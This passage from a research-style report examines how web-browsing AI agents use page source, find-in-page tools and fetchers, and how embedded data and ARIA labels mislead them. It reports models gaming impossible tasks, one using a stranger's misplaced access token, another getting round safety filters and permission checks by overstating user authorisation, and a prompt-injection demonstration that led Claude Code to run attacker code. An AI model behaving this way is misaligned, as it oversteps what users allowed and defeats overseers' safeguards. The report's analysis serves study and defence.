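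The broken web interfaces most resemble what GPT-5.4 did at the shoe shop, except that nobody had told GPT-5.4 to stay within the visible page. The invented email is worse because the recipient would think it was real. Giving an undated old schedule to someone who asked for upcoming classes would be a milder case of the same problem.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a test of this kind. It lists the share of impossible tasks in graphical interfaces in which each model "hacked", without separating planted shortcuts from other workarounds.

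| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Opus hacked more often when the prompt told it not to. The increase may be chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. A similar instruction did help when Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 impossible coding tasks, reducing the rate from 50% to 23%. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one setting will work in another. The results for Mythos Preview are more encouraging, because it was the more capable model and a prompt reduced its hacking rate by more than two thirds.

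These rates come from tasks that the testers had made impossible, so they don't measure how often the models overstep in ordinary work. But Anthropic's staff saw similar behaviour when they used Opus 4.6 themselves. In one case, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. Reading a public archive is different because it doesn't use anyone's credentials.

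In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and some even rarer behaviour, all aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. That figure can't be compared with the rates for impossible tasks, because it covers all kinds of work, most of which probably gave the model nothing to work around.

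### Scripts that failed

Some workarounds fail even when nobody would object to them. Opus 4.6 still failed some tasks when it had 200 steps instead of 100. Jang and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited steps it would have completed at most 172 of the 200 tasks (86%), so at least 28 failed for reasons other than running out of steps. One recurring reason was that Opus sometimes abandoned good progress in the browser for a script that didn't work.

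Their example is the clinical-trials task, which Opus failed after switching to Python even though ClinicalTrials.gov was working. The site's API is public, so access was not an issue either. Opus used the code to collect more data, which never reached the document. GPT-5.4 also used code when it pasted the table of surgeons, but it did so to fill in the user's spreadsheet.

In these longer runs, Opus failed more often because it browsed thoroughly but never wrote up what it had found than because of scripts. For a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing the rates at Arlo hotels for every weekend in May. It filtered a list of Yankees home games but never opened the individual games to note the prices, and it ran out of steps before writing the summary. Jang and colleagues don't say how many failures were of each kind.

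Writing down the results so far before starting something new would have helped in both cases. If Opus had added the trials it had already opened to the document before turning to Python, it would probably have met some of the seven criteria even though the script failed.

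## Search agents that are given find-in-page and page source as tools

In the Odysseys runs, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 used Chrome's ordinary functions to search pages and open page source. Other developers give agents these functions as ready-made commands. Some agents have had a find-in-page command since at least 2021, when OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web.

### WebGPT's commands

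*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a model a text-only browser to answer questions such as why people consider certain words "bad". The model cited web pages to support its answers. At each step it received the question, the text at its current place in the page and a summary of its past actions, and had to reply with one of ten commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Search` | Sends a query to Bing |
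| `Clicked on link` | Opens the link with a given number |
| `Find in page` | Scrolls to the next place where a given text occurs |
| `Quote` | Saves a passage as a reference |
| `Scrolled down`, `Scrolled up` | Move through the page |
| `Top`, `Back` | Return to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| `End: Nonsense` or `Controversial` | Stops without answering |

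The find command ignored capitalisation. It could not find text in JSON-LD because the harness had already used Mozilla's Readability program to reduce each page to its main text. The agent had no command for opening the page source.

GPT-3 could not use this browser without training because it had never seen the format of the commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore paid contractors to answer questions in a graphical version of the browser with almost the same commands. They collected about 6,200 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. They then trained the model to predict the contractor's next command from a text description of the situation, which is called behaviour cloning. If contractors often searched a long page for a name from the question, the model learned to do so too.

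After the imitation training, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. People preferred the resulting answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time.

### Search, open and find

More recent agents often have just three browsing tools. Li, Huang and Yu (2026), in *RIVO*, a system that redirects research agents when their searches become unproductive, specify them for a small model called LiteResearcher-4B:

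- `search` takes a query and returns titles, addresses and summaries, ten by default.
- `open` takes a link number or a full address. It can start at a given line and show a given number of lines, and it has a yes-or-no option called `view_source`.
- `find` looks for an exact string in an open page.

The design almost certainly comes from OpenAI, which released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 with weights anyone can download. OpenAI (2025) defines a browser tool with the same three functions in its guide to the models' message format. All six fields of `open` and both fields of `find` have the same names as in RIVO.

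The tool probably reached RIVO through *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used gpt-oss-120b to produce example runs for training smaller models. *OpenResearcher* kept OpenAI's tool descriptions, including the rule against quoting more than ten words from a page, but dropped a `source` field from `search` that RIVO's version also lacks. Li, Huang and Yu also built their dataset from *OpenResearcher*'s questions and followed its evaluation procedure.

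Other harnesses vary the design. Ollama, a program for running language models, has an example script for gpt-oss that provides all three functions but leaves out `view_source`. Debian's *web-search-gpt-oss.py* reproduces this script. *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research, has separate commands for finding a keyword in a page and for moving to the next match.

The rain jacket from the start of this reference shows how `view_source` could help. Suppose a harness doesn't run scripts but returns the original HTML on request. An agent could then find out whether the jacket comes in medium with four calls. The results here are invented:

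```text
search({"query": "Northfold Alder rain jacket medium"})
    page 0: search results; link 0 is the product page

open({"cursor": 0, "id": 0})
    page 1: the title and no other text

open({"cursor": 0, "id": 0, "view_source": true})
    page 2: the HTML, as numbered lines

find({"cursor": 2, "pattern": "\"size\": \"M\""})
    page 3: the entry for size M, with "OutOfStock" below it
```

The `cursor` number identifies the earlier page a call refers to. The last search would fail on the many sites that remove unnecessary spaces from their code, because it includes a space after the colon. Searching for `"M"` alone would be a better second attempt.

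Agents sometimes use find-in-page when they don't need to. In one example, which Li, Jiang and colleagues present as a model of efficiency, the agent had to identify the writer Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day for 27 June 2022. It searched, opened the right page, for "jingoism", and got back all 23 lines at once, including a quotation from Annie Levin, the correct answer. It still opened the page again, ran a find, and opened the page a third time before answering.

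### What the find tool adds

Li, Jiang and colleagues give the best measurements of how often agents use `find`. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt about 6,000 difficult questions 16 times each, searching a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Runs that ended in a correct answer averaged 22.1 searches, 13.4 opens and 2.8 finds, while failed runs averaged 48.7 searches, 19.6 opens and 3.2 finds. Overall, about one call in 18 was a find.

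Even so, removing the tool lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard questions with its own document collection. The researchers tested the model with different sets of tools.

| Tools available | Correct answers | Average tool calls | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 43.9% | 70.6 | 80,500 |
| `search`, `open` | 56.4% | 53.6 | 58,100 |
| `search`, `open`, `find` | 62.2% | 50.0 | 52,200 |

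The find tool raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, or about 48 correct answers, and made the runs slightly shorter. That is a large gain from a few calls per run, and it makes sense if the agent uses `find` mainly on long documents, where it would otherwise read thousands of irrelevant words.

The gain may not carry over to other agents or to the live web. The documents were stored text, so `find` could not miss words that were still loading. gpt-oss was also familiar with the tool, and a model can do worse without its usual tools even if they are not very useful in themselves. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) shows how large such effects can be in programming. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the larger gpt-oss model scores 62.4% in OpenAI's own tests but 26% on a public leaderboard that uses a different harness. Mavrin gave the smaller model the tools and message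 format it apparently had in training, and it scored 60.4%, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%.

No comparable measurements seem to exist for `view_source`. Li, Jiang and colleagues count the calls to `open` without saying how many used the option, and they never test the agent without it. Their setup could not have shown its value, because the documents appear to be text already extracted from web pages, without the HTML. They have released their runs, so anyone could count how often the agent tried the option. Measuring whether it helps would require live or saved pages with their original HTML, including some broken pages.

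### Three meanings of "emergent"

"Emergent", as a description of GPT-5.4's use of page source, could mean that nobody asked for it, that nobody trained the model to do it, or that the model had no tool for it.

Nobody told GPT-5.4 to read page source in any of the 23 runs, but that is little evidence of where the behaviour came from. WebGPT also searched within pages without its users telling it to, because it had learned to do so from contractors' demonstrations.

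It is unknown whether anyone trained GPT-5.4 to read page source, but there is some reason to suspect that its training at least allowed it. OpenAI says it trained the gpt-oss models with a browser tool, and the version of that tool it published eight months before the Odysseys study has a `view_source` option. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 with a similar tool, the model may have had many opportunities to learn that the source of a blank page can contain the answer.

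This is only circumstantial evidence, because a model can have an option in training and rarely use it. GPT-5.4 would also have had to transfer the habit from a setting in a function call to an address typed into Chrome. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the browsing tool only as a way to call search and open functions, and doesn't mention page source.

The harness gave GPT-5.4 no tool for reading page source, but Chrome already had a function for it, which GPT-5.4 chose to use when it was useful. Whether GPT-5.4 had a tool for this therefore depends on whether a browser function counts as one.

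Many harnesses leave similar possibilities open. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave its agent twelve commands modelled on human browsing. None of them finds text or shows source, but one presses any combination of keys and another opens any address, so an agent could try Ctrl+F or a `view-source:` address. Ctrl+F would probably be useless, because this agent reads the page's accessibility tree, which wouldn't include the browser's search box.

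A dedicated tool can still make a behaviour much more common. When Mavrin asked gpt-oss to explore a code repository without defining any tools, it tried to call a directory-listing tool in 29% of samples, compared with 99% once he defined the tool. For a code-search tool, the rate rose from 4% to 59%. If page source follows the same pattern, GPT-5.4 would have read it more often with a `view_source` option than it did in Odysseys, where it had to generate the browser command itself.

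### Where the behaviour could come from

One likely source is text about web development in the model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Tutorials and forum answers often tell readers to open a page's source and search for a string. OpenAI says its pretraining data for gpt-oss focused on science, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5.4's search terms at the shoe shop, such as `variants` and `InStock`, are words a developer would try. Pretraining could easily explain how GPT-5.4 knew what to do, but it is less clear that it explains why the model did this during a shopping task, when it could have gone to another shop.

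Reinforcement learning could explain that. In this later stage, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate or even think of those actions. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably make it more likely to do it again, even though no contractor had done it.

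A simplified example shows how quickly a rare action can spread. Suppose a model opens the source in 1% of its attempts on blank pages. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others 20%. The developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them:

```text
share of source-reading among the successful attempts
  = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.20)
  = 3.9%
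```

If the retrained model reproduces that share, the odds that it opens the source have quadrupled. After a second round the share is about 14%, and after a third it is 39%. The numbers are invented, and most reinforcement learning uses more complicated updates, but the share moves in the same direction. If the training pages all load properly, however, opening the source brings no advantage and the share stays at 1%.

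Human demonstrations are the third possibility. OpenAI used them to teach WebGPT find-in-page, and a few contractors with web development experience could have demonstrated how to use page source, which ordinary shoppers would be unlikely to do.

Demonstrations can also come from other models. Yu and colleagues trained BrowserAgent on 5,300 runs produced by GPT-4.1, and Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model on runs produced by gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model scored about the same on BrowseComp-Plus whether it was trained only on correct runs (54.8%) or only on incorrect ones (55.1%). A model can apparently learn useful ways of browsing from another model's failures. It might pick up a habit like source-reading in the same way, though that wouldn't explain how the first model learned it.

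These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, GPT-5.4 learned about page source from text and learned through reinforcement learning to use this knowledge when a page failed. Demonstrations may have helped, but they aren't needed to explain the behaviour.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when source-reading should appear:

| Main cause | What researchers should see |
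|---|---|
| Text in pretraining | The model already suggests it before any later training, and so do models from other companies |
| Reinforcement learning | It becomes more common during this stage, especially if pages break in training |
| Human demonstrations | It appears in the contractors' records and increases after the model learns from them |

OpenAI could check all of this for GPT-5.4 by giving the same blank pages to saved versions of the model from different stages of training. It could also search its training records for `view-source:`. Outsiders can't do either, and public documents don't provide the missing information. Even the gpt-oss model card says only that the post-training data covered a wide range of problems "from coding, math, science, and more". It doesn't say whether the browsing tasks used live websites, how often pages failed or whether the model ever opened their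 source.

Outsiders can test models from different companies in the same harness on identical blank pages. If all of them open the page source, shared pretraining text becomes a more likely explanation, although the companies may also use similar reinforcement learning. If only OpenAI's models do it, the cause is probably OpenAI's own training.

Researchers can also look directly for traces of training in open-weight models. Mavrin gave 651 pieces of reasoning from coding runs to gpt-oss-20b, without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call anyway. The model did this in a small share of the samples, but it repeatedly used the same names, such as `container.exec` in 4.8% of cases. Mavrin concludes that the model had used these tools in training.

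Asking the model what tools it had was much less informative. Its answers listed more than 170 tools in one group, most of which Mavrin judged to be made up. `delete_file` appeared in 9% of its answers, but the model never tried to call it. A test for source-reading should therefore count a model's actions and ignore its answers about its training.

A similar test would be easy to run for page source. Researchers could give gpt-oss the browser tool without the `view_source` option, as Ollama's script does, and show it blank and working versions of the same pages. Mavrin's harness already reports an error when a model uses an argument the tool doesn't have. If gpt-oss often tried to set `view_source` on the blank pages but not on the working ones, that would be strong evidence of a habit from training, because few people outside OpenAI would have written about this option before the models'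 release.

The same test would be harder to interpret for GPT-5.4, because `view-source:` is a public browser command that appears in many tutorials and the model could have learned it almost anywhere. A positive result for gpt-oss would make it more likely, but would not prove, that OpenAI's later models learned the habit in the same way.

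## Commercial search services that discard embedded data before the model sees it

OpenAI's gpt-oss browser tool lets a model request a page's source. The search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers don't seem to have a similar option. Their fetchers download the whole HTML file, but the services apparently discard any JSON-LD in it before the model can read it.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Saudi university KAUST, found this by testing the services from outside. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they asked each service about pages on two websites of their own, then compared the answers with the sites' request logs. The models were OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's grok-4.3.

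### Codes in five places

The test pages contained codes such as `TRUNC-3f9a1c0b7d2e`, which the server computed from a secret key. A model can't guess such a code or know it from training, so a correct code in an answer shows that the model received that part of the page. Each address also included a tag identifying the service, so the researchers could recognise a fetcher in the log even if it presented itself as an ordinary browser.

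To test scripts, they built a small page with five codes. The first was always in an ordinary paragraph, to check that the page had reached the model. The other four were in a different place in each version of the page.

| Version | Location of the four codes | Visible in a browser | Readable in the source | In the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | Ordinary paragraphs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
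| Inline script | Scrambled, in a script on the page | Yes | No | No |
| External script | Scrambled, in a separate file | Yes | No | No |
| Data block | JSON that a script copies onto the page | Yes | Yes | No |
| JSON-LD | A JSON-LD block | No | Yes | No |

The researchers repeated the test three times with new pages and got the same result each time. All three services returned every code from the plain HTML version and only the first code from the others.

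The two scrambled versions show whether a fetcher runs scripts. Only the page's own decoder could unscramble the codes, so reading the script as text would not have revealed them. No service returned these codes or even downloaded the external file.

The data block and JSON-LD versions were much easier because the codes were plain text in HTML that the fetchers had already downloaded. An agent with view-source and Ctrl+F, like GPT-5.4 at the shoe shop, could have found them in a few steps.

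### Why the codes probably disappeared

Chen and colleagues infer that the fetchers delete all script elements when they convert HTML to text. Conversion programs commonly do this because most script elements contain code that is useless to a reader, but deleting them also removes JSON-LD.

The models are unlikely to have received the blocks and overlooked the codes, because the question asked for the codes directly. In a separate test, the researchers served similar text as a standalone JSON file, and all three services returned every code, so the models can evidently read codes in JSON that reaches them.

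The researchers can't confirm their explanation because they see only the request and the answer, and something else in between could remove the data. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes one such step in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For most fetches, a separate model call answers a question about the page, and the main model receives that answer instead of the page. Developers should be able to check Anthropic's search service more directly. According to the company's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, the service's reply includes the text it retrieved, so a developer could search that text for the missing block.

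A newer version of the same tool still didn't return the hidden codes when Chen and colleagues tried it. This version lets the model write a program that filters the fetched content, and Anthropic lists processing structured data among its uses. A program with access to the raw HTML could extract the JSON-LD in one line, but this one probably receives the page only after the converter has removed the scripts.

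The filtering also used roughly 8 to 22 times as many input tokens as the basic tool on 8-kilobyte pages, and one call on a 128-kilobyte page cost about $4. These pages suited it poorly, though, because the question required codes from all over the page, which left little to filter out.

The web hosting company Vercel was more optimistic about embedded data in an older analysis, *The rise of the AI crawler*. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers don't run JavaScript, but said that JSON in the initial HTML "may still be indexed". Vercel looked mainly at server traffic, which shows what a crawler downloads but not what a model later reads. Its remark also covers crawlers that collect training data or build search indexes, and these may keep embedded data that a live fetcher drops. Both findings can therefore be true, but Chen and colleagues' test is the better guide to what happens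 when a user asks about a particular page.

### Tests of other assistants

In most tests, consumer AI apps fail to report text placed in JSON-LD. In March 2026, Writesonic, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, put 62 invented words in different parts of a page for its *AI crawler study* and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Copilot which words they could find. None reported the word in the JSON-LD block, but all six reported the one in microdata, an alternative format that attaches Schema.org labels to the visible text. The microdata result doesn't show that the apps read the labels, because the word itself was ordinary text.

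Test results differ more for scripts. Grok, DeepSeek and Copilot ran scripts in Writesonic's test, but the developer service from xAI, Grok's maker, did not in Chen and colleagues' study. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually render your JavaScript when grounding* reports that no major American assistant used text added by a script, while four Chinese assistants and France's Mistral did. That contradicts Writesonic's result for Microsoft's Copilot. A company's app and its developer service may use different fetchers, and either can change from month to month.

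One small experiment conflicts with the result on JSON-LD. In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Williams-Cook describes a page for a fictional T-shirt company whose address appeared only in a JSON-LD block. ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave the address when he asked for it. The block used made-up labels such as `puddle`, so he concludes that the assistants read it as ordinary text.

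How the page reached the assistants may explain the difference. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) mentions that Williams-Cook waited before he asked his question, which could have given a search engine time to index the page. According to searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025*, search engines extract structured data when they index a page, but a chatbot that fetches the page directly gets only the visible text. Chen and colleagues used new pages in every trial, so search engines were very unlikely to have indexed them. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT's fetcher after February.

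A service could therefore still learn the rain jacket's stock status from a search index, but the status might be out of date. The shop can solve the problem more reliably by writing "Medium: sold out" as ordinary text in the HTML. The Chancery Lane Project (2026) made a similar change on its own site after finding that AI search largely missed its JSON-LD. It got better results by putting the same information in the readable text.

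### Retries and remembered errors

An agent with a browser can reload a failed page or wait a minute, but a model behind a fetcher depends on the fetcher to do this. The table gives Chen and colleagues' counts of requests per question for some other kinds of failure.

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors, then the working page | 3 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Error 503, "wait ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
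| Refusal (403) | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Empty page with status 200 | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |

xAI's numbers say little about retries, since its fetcher treats healthy pages the same way. OpenAI's retries can help the user. When the page worked on the third request, OpenAI's fetcher was still trying, but Anthropic's had stopped after the first error. No fetcher waited the ten seconds that the server asked for.

The empty page most resembles the blank page at the shoe shop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each requested the empty page once and stopped, presumably because the status code indicated success.

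Like Anthropic's fetcher, those from OpenAI and xAI can keep reporting a repaired page as broken. OpenAI's sent no new request for about the first 25 minutes after a repair. After that it downloaded the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials the answer still quoted the old error. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool answers from a stored copy and uses the new download to update that copy for the next question. Outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than updated ones, which fits this explanation. xAI's fetcher detected repairs quickly after a 503 or 403 error, but after a 404 it never detected them during the test.

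If a user asks about the jacket while the shop's site is down for five minutes, then asks again 15 minutes later, OpenAI's or Anthropic's service would probably report that the page is still broken. An agent with a browser could reload the page to check whether it works again.

### Whether fetchers obey robots.txt

Some fetchers may also decline to open a page if the site's robots.txt file disallows it. In Chen and colleagues' logs, only Anthropic's fetcher requested this file, and it kept a copy for about an hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it, and the researchers found no request they could attribute to xAI. Their sites allowed every visitor, so the logs don't show whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

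The companies' stated policies are consistent with this. Anthropic says all its bots honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. OpenAI says of its equivalent, ChatGPT-User, that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user initiates the visit. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, an earlier version of OpenAI's page applied the rules to ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

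OpenAI has a reasonable argument, since a person's browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service also used the downloaded copy to answer other customers' questions, which makes the visit harder to describe as one user's browsing.

Search Engine Journal reports that 26% of North American websites disallow Claude-User, compared with 9% in Europe. It also reports that ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it. Anthropic's tools may not always comply with robots.txt either. Saxton found that Claude Code fetched an Amazon page even though Amazon's robots.txt disallowed Claude's fetcher, and that it got code without any product text. By contrast, Claude Code refused to open the BBC's site because of Anthropic's own safety blocklist, although the BBC's robots.txt blocks only the training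 crawler.

Anthropic's policy page covers its crawlers and fetchers, and refers readers to a separate page for the browsers it hosts for Claude, so a developer can't assume the same rules apply when a model switches from a fetcher to a browser.

### Pages that fail without an error

A model can only look for another route if it detects that something is missing. About a fifth of the successful downloads in Zhang's study lacked the page's main content. The share ranged from 9.8% for pages that sites list in llms.txt, a file meant for AI readers, to 26.3% for pages from the 10,000 most popular sites. Zhang also requested random addresses that didn't exist, and 13.1% of the sites that responded reported success.

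Zhang did not test whether agents notice such failures. The closest evidence is a test of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Zhang gave it the address, title and text of each downloaded page and asked it to classify the page as content, an error, a bot check, a shell or one of a few other types. The model recognised 57% of the unusable pages but only 33% of the shells, most of which it classified as content. The shells included product listings that only said "Loading".

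A simple rule did better. It flagged a page if the text was shorter than 930 characters, the site had redirected the request to its home page, or the page resembled the site's response to a random address. It caught 86% of the unusable pages and 81% of the shells. Both methods wrongly flagged about 6% of good pages.

These figures come from only 99 unusable pages, 31 of which were Zhang's random addresses. Without those, the rule caught 79% and the model 50%. The best current models would probably do better than Qwen3-32B, but Zhang's prompt told the model to look for failures, and an agent in the middle of a shopping task gets no such instruction.

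The format in which the model receives the page also matters. GPT-5.4 saw a screenshot of an empty window, which is hard to mistake for a product page. When a converter processes a shell, the model gets a title and perhaps a menu and footer, which can look like a short but complete page. The model may then conclude that the shop doesn't list the jacket's sizes.

Zhang shows how large this kind of error can become. In the study, a language model judged whether downloaded copies of web pages that AI systems had cited in 2023, when answering experts' questions, still supported the claims. When every successful download counted as the page, 21.9% of the sources no longer seemed to support their claims. Without error messages, bot checks, shells and other unusable pages, the figure was 5.8%. The mistake resembles Opus 4.6's with the Brave page, where a missing word seemed to show that the page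 was irrelevant.

A harness can prevent many of these failures without help from the model. Zhang simulated one that downloads each page without a browser and opens a browser only when the simple rule flags a problem. It needed the browser for 20% of pages and obtained the main content of 81.4%, slightly more than a harness that always used the browser. It took an average of 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 for the always-browser harness. The share of pages that reached the model in unusable form fell from 25.7% to 7.8%.

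### The jacket page through a fetcher and a browser

The table shows what each kind of agent could find out about the medium jacket if the fetcher doesn't run scripts and removes script elements, and the browser agent can use view-source.

| State of the page | Fetcher | Full browser |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Title only | "Sold out" on the screen |
| The script crashes | Title only | Blank screen, but `OutOfStock` in the source |
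| The script works, no JSON-LD | Title only | "Sold out" on the screen |
| The script crashes, no JSON-LD | Title only | Blank screen and no answer in the source |
| The HTML text includes "Medium: sold out" | The answer | The answer |

The fetcher's output is the same in the first four rows, so the model can't tell a working page from a broken one. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the stock status never reaches it. It could look for another shop or a search result that mentions the size, or tell the user it couldn't find out. But it couldn't do what GPT-5.4 did at the shoe shop, even if it knew where the data was.

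Harnesses can remove other workarounds too. Some shops publish a product's data as a separate JSON file, at an address that a knowledgeable agent could work out. All three services can read JSON files, but Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so Claude couldn't try one it had worked out itself. This rule helps protect users' private information, which a hostile page could otherwise get the model to put into an address and send to an attacker's server.

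The size of GPT-5.4's advantage in Odysseys therefore depends partly on the researchers giving it a complete version of Chrome. With a fetcher like these, the same model would have had no page source to open. If a model rarely reads page source in a commercial product, that is weak evidence about the model unless the product lets it read the source.

The restriction also fails if the model has another way to access the web. Claude Code can often run shell commands, including `curl`, which downloads a page's raw HTML. Claude could then find the jacket's JSON-LD even though the fetch tool had removed it.

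Trying another route when a page fails can be dangerous. Saxton recounts a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code had to summarise a website. The fetch tool failed, so the model downloaded the page with `curl`, and the attack then tricked it into running the attacker's code. This worked in up to 80% of a small number of trials. Using `curl` was a sensible response to the failure, but it removed the separation between untrusted text and a model that could run commands.

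Search services could provide the useful part of this workaround with less risk. A fetcher could keep JSON-LD blocks, delete the other scripts and pass the result to a model that can't run commands. The model would then have the jacket's stock status even if the page's script failed. An attacker could still hide instructions in the JSON-LD, but the model would have far less power to act on them.

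## Pages whose code and visible text disagree

Reading a page's code helps only if the code is accurate. Staff or customers will probably notice a wrong price on a shop's visible page, but few of them open the source, so a mistake there can last for months. Agents that never open the source can have the same problem, because many of them choose buttons by names that exist only in the code.

### Two buttons with misleading labels

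An HTML element can have an ARIA label, a name that screen readers announce in place of the visible text. The label also replaces that text in the accessibility tree, which agents use to identify buttons and links, according to Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents*. A site can therefore show people one word and give agents another:

```html
<button aria-label="Cancel">Save</button>
<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>
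```

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test by Merj, a web consulting company, on a page with this kind of fault. Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. If Merj swapped the labels as in the example above, this agent probably looked for "Save" in the accessibility tree and clicked the button that a person would see as "Cancel".

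A result of 25 out of 25 is not chance, but it comes from one agent on one page, which was one of 100 purpose-built tests. Zecchini warns that a newer model may pass a test that an older one failed a few months earlier. Merj also has a commercial reason to publicise such failures, since companies may pay it to find and fix them.

### Whether models follow the screen or the code

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, gave several models a screenshot of a web page and a text version of its code in which the researchers had changed one string. In one case, a control read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the code. The correct answer was always the one on the screen.

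GPT-5.4 read 93% of the 120 screenshots correctly when it had no code. When it also received the altered code, it gave the code's version 55% of the time. The six other models did so 41% to 79% of the time. Two people who worked through 120 cases from across the study followed the code 3% of the time.

An instruction to trust the screenshot helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. Among the cases it had read correctly from the screenshot alone, the share in which it switched to the code's version fell from 51% to 5%. But the same kind of instruction hardly helped four smaller models that had to click something, because their harness made them choose from a list taken from the code. The researchers also had one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, specify its clicks in different ways:

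| How the model specifies its click | Followed the altered code |
|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% |
| The element's ID | 64% |
| The element's number in a list | 90% |
| The element's text label | 98% |

This could explain Merj's result. An agent that has to pick a button by its label will click the wrong one almost every time, even if it can read the screen perfectly. Clicking by coordinates avoids this problem, but the same model missed 43% of its targets that way when the code and the screen agreed.

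Such mistakes can be hard to undo. In simple browser tasks that needed at least two clicks, three models completed the task at most 3% of the time after following altered code at the first step, even though everything they saw afterwards was accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also collected 225 mismatches from 38 live websites without editing the pages. When an ARIA label or tooltip differed from the visible text, four open-weight models almost always reported the visible text. Most of these labels described the element in other words, so they weren't plausible answers to the question. But when the code held an older value of a clock, counter or price ticker, the models reported the old value in 38% to 88% of cases. That range comes from only 42 cases on 11 sites, but this result is more worrying for shopping, because an out-of-date stock status also looks like a plausible answer.

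Relying on the code is sensible when the screen is unreadable. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, accuracy fell to about chance, and adding the correct code raised it to at least 95%. A blank page, like the one GPT-5.4 encountered at the shoe shop, is an extreme case because the agent has to use the code and has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

### How JSON-LD goes wrong

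Many errors come from caching, or storing a finished copy of a page so the server doesn't have to rebuild it for every visitor. Suppose the rain jacket's shop builds the product page at 9:00, when medium is in stock, and sells the last medium at 11:00. A visitor at noon gets the stored HTML, whose three-hour-old JSON-LD still lists medium as `InStock`. Then `product.js` requests the current stock and marks the button "Sold out", so the JSON-LD and the button disagree even though every part of the site worked as designed.

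A price on the screen can have a second copy in the code. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes how Booking.com hides the visible price from the accessibility tree and puts a separate copy next to it for screen readers. Amazon does the same. The two copies presumably match normally, but the site has to keep both up to date.

Templates are another source of errors. Shop software usually generates JSON-LD by filling a template with the product's details, and if that step fails, the placeholder stays in the page, for example `"name": "{{ product.title }}"`. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of four large companies' websites, in which one site published template text like this as a product name and two used type names that don't exist in Schema.org. An agent can easily recognise a leftover placeholder, but it would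 have much more trouble with a template in which `InStock` is fixed, so that every product is marked as in stock.

Some owners also write markup mainly to influence search engines. *Heuristics for publishing dynamic content as structured data with schema.org* (2018) says that early search engines relied on sites' own descriptions of their pages, until spammers filled these with things the pages didn't contain. Search engines then began to penalize sites whose descriptions didn't match their pages.

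Google still has such a rule. A company blog post by Anglera quotes Google's instructions to shops: "Structured data must match the values that are shown to the user." A shop that breaks the rule can lose the price and availability details in its search results, and in serious cases Google may treat the markup as spam. Search Engine Journal describes a job site that Google penalised because the salary range in its structured data differed from the one on the page.

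The rule helps agents because it gives shops a financial reason to keep the two versions the same. It can't guarantee that they match at any given moment, since Google doesn't check every page whenever stock changes.

### How often the two versions differ

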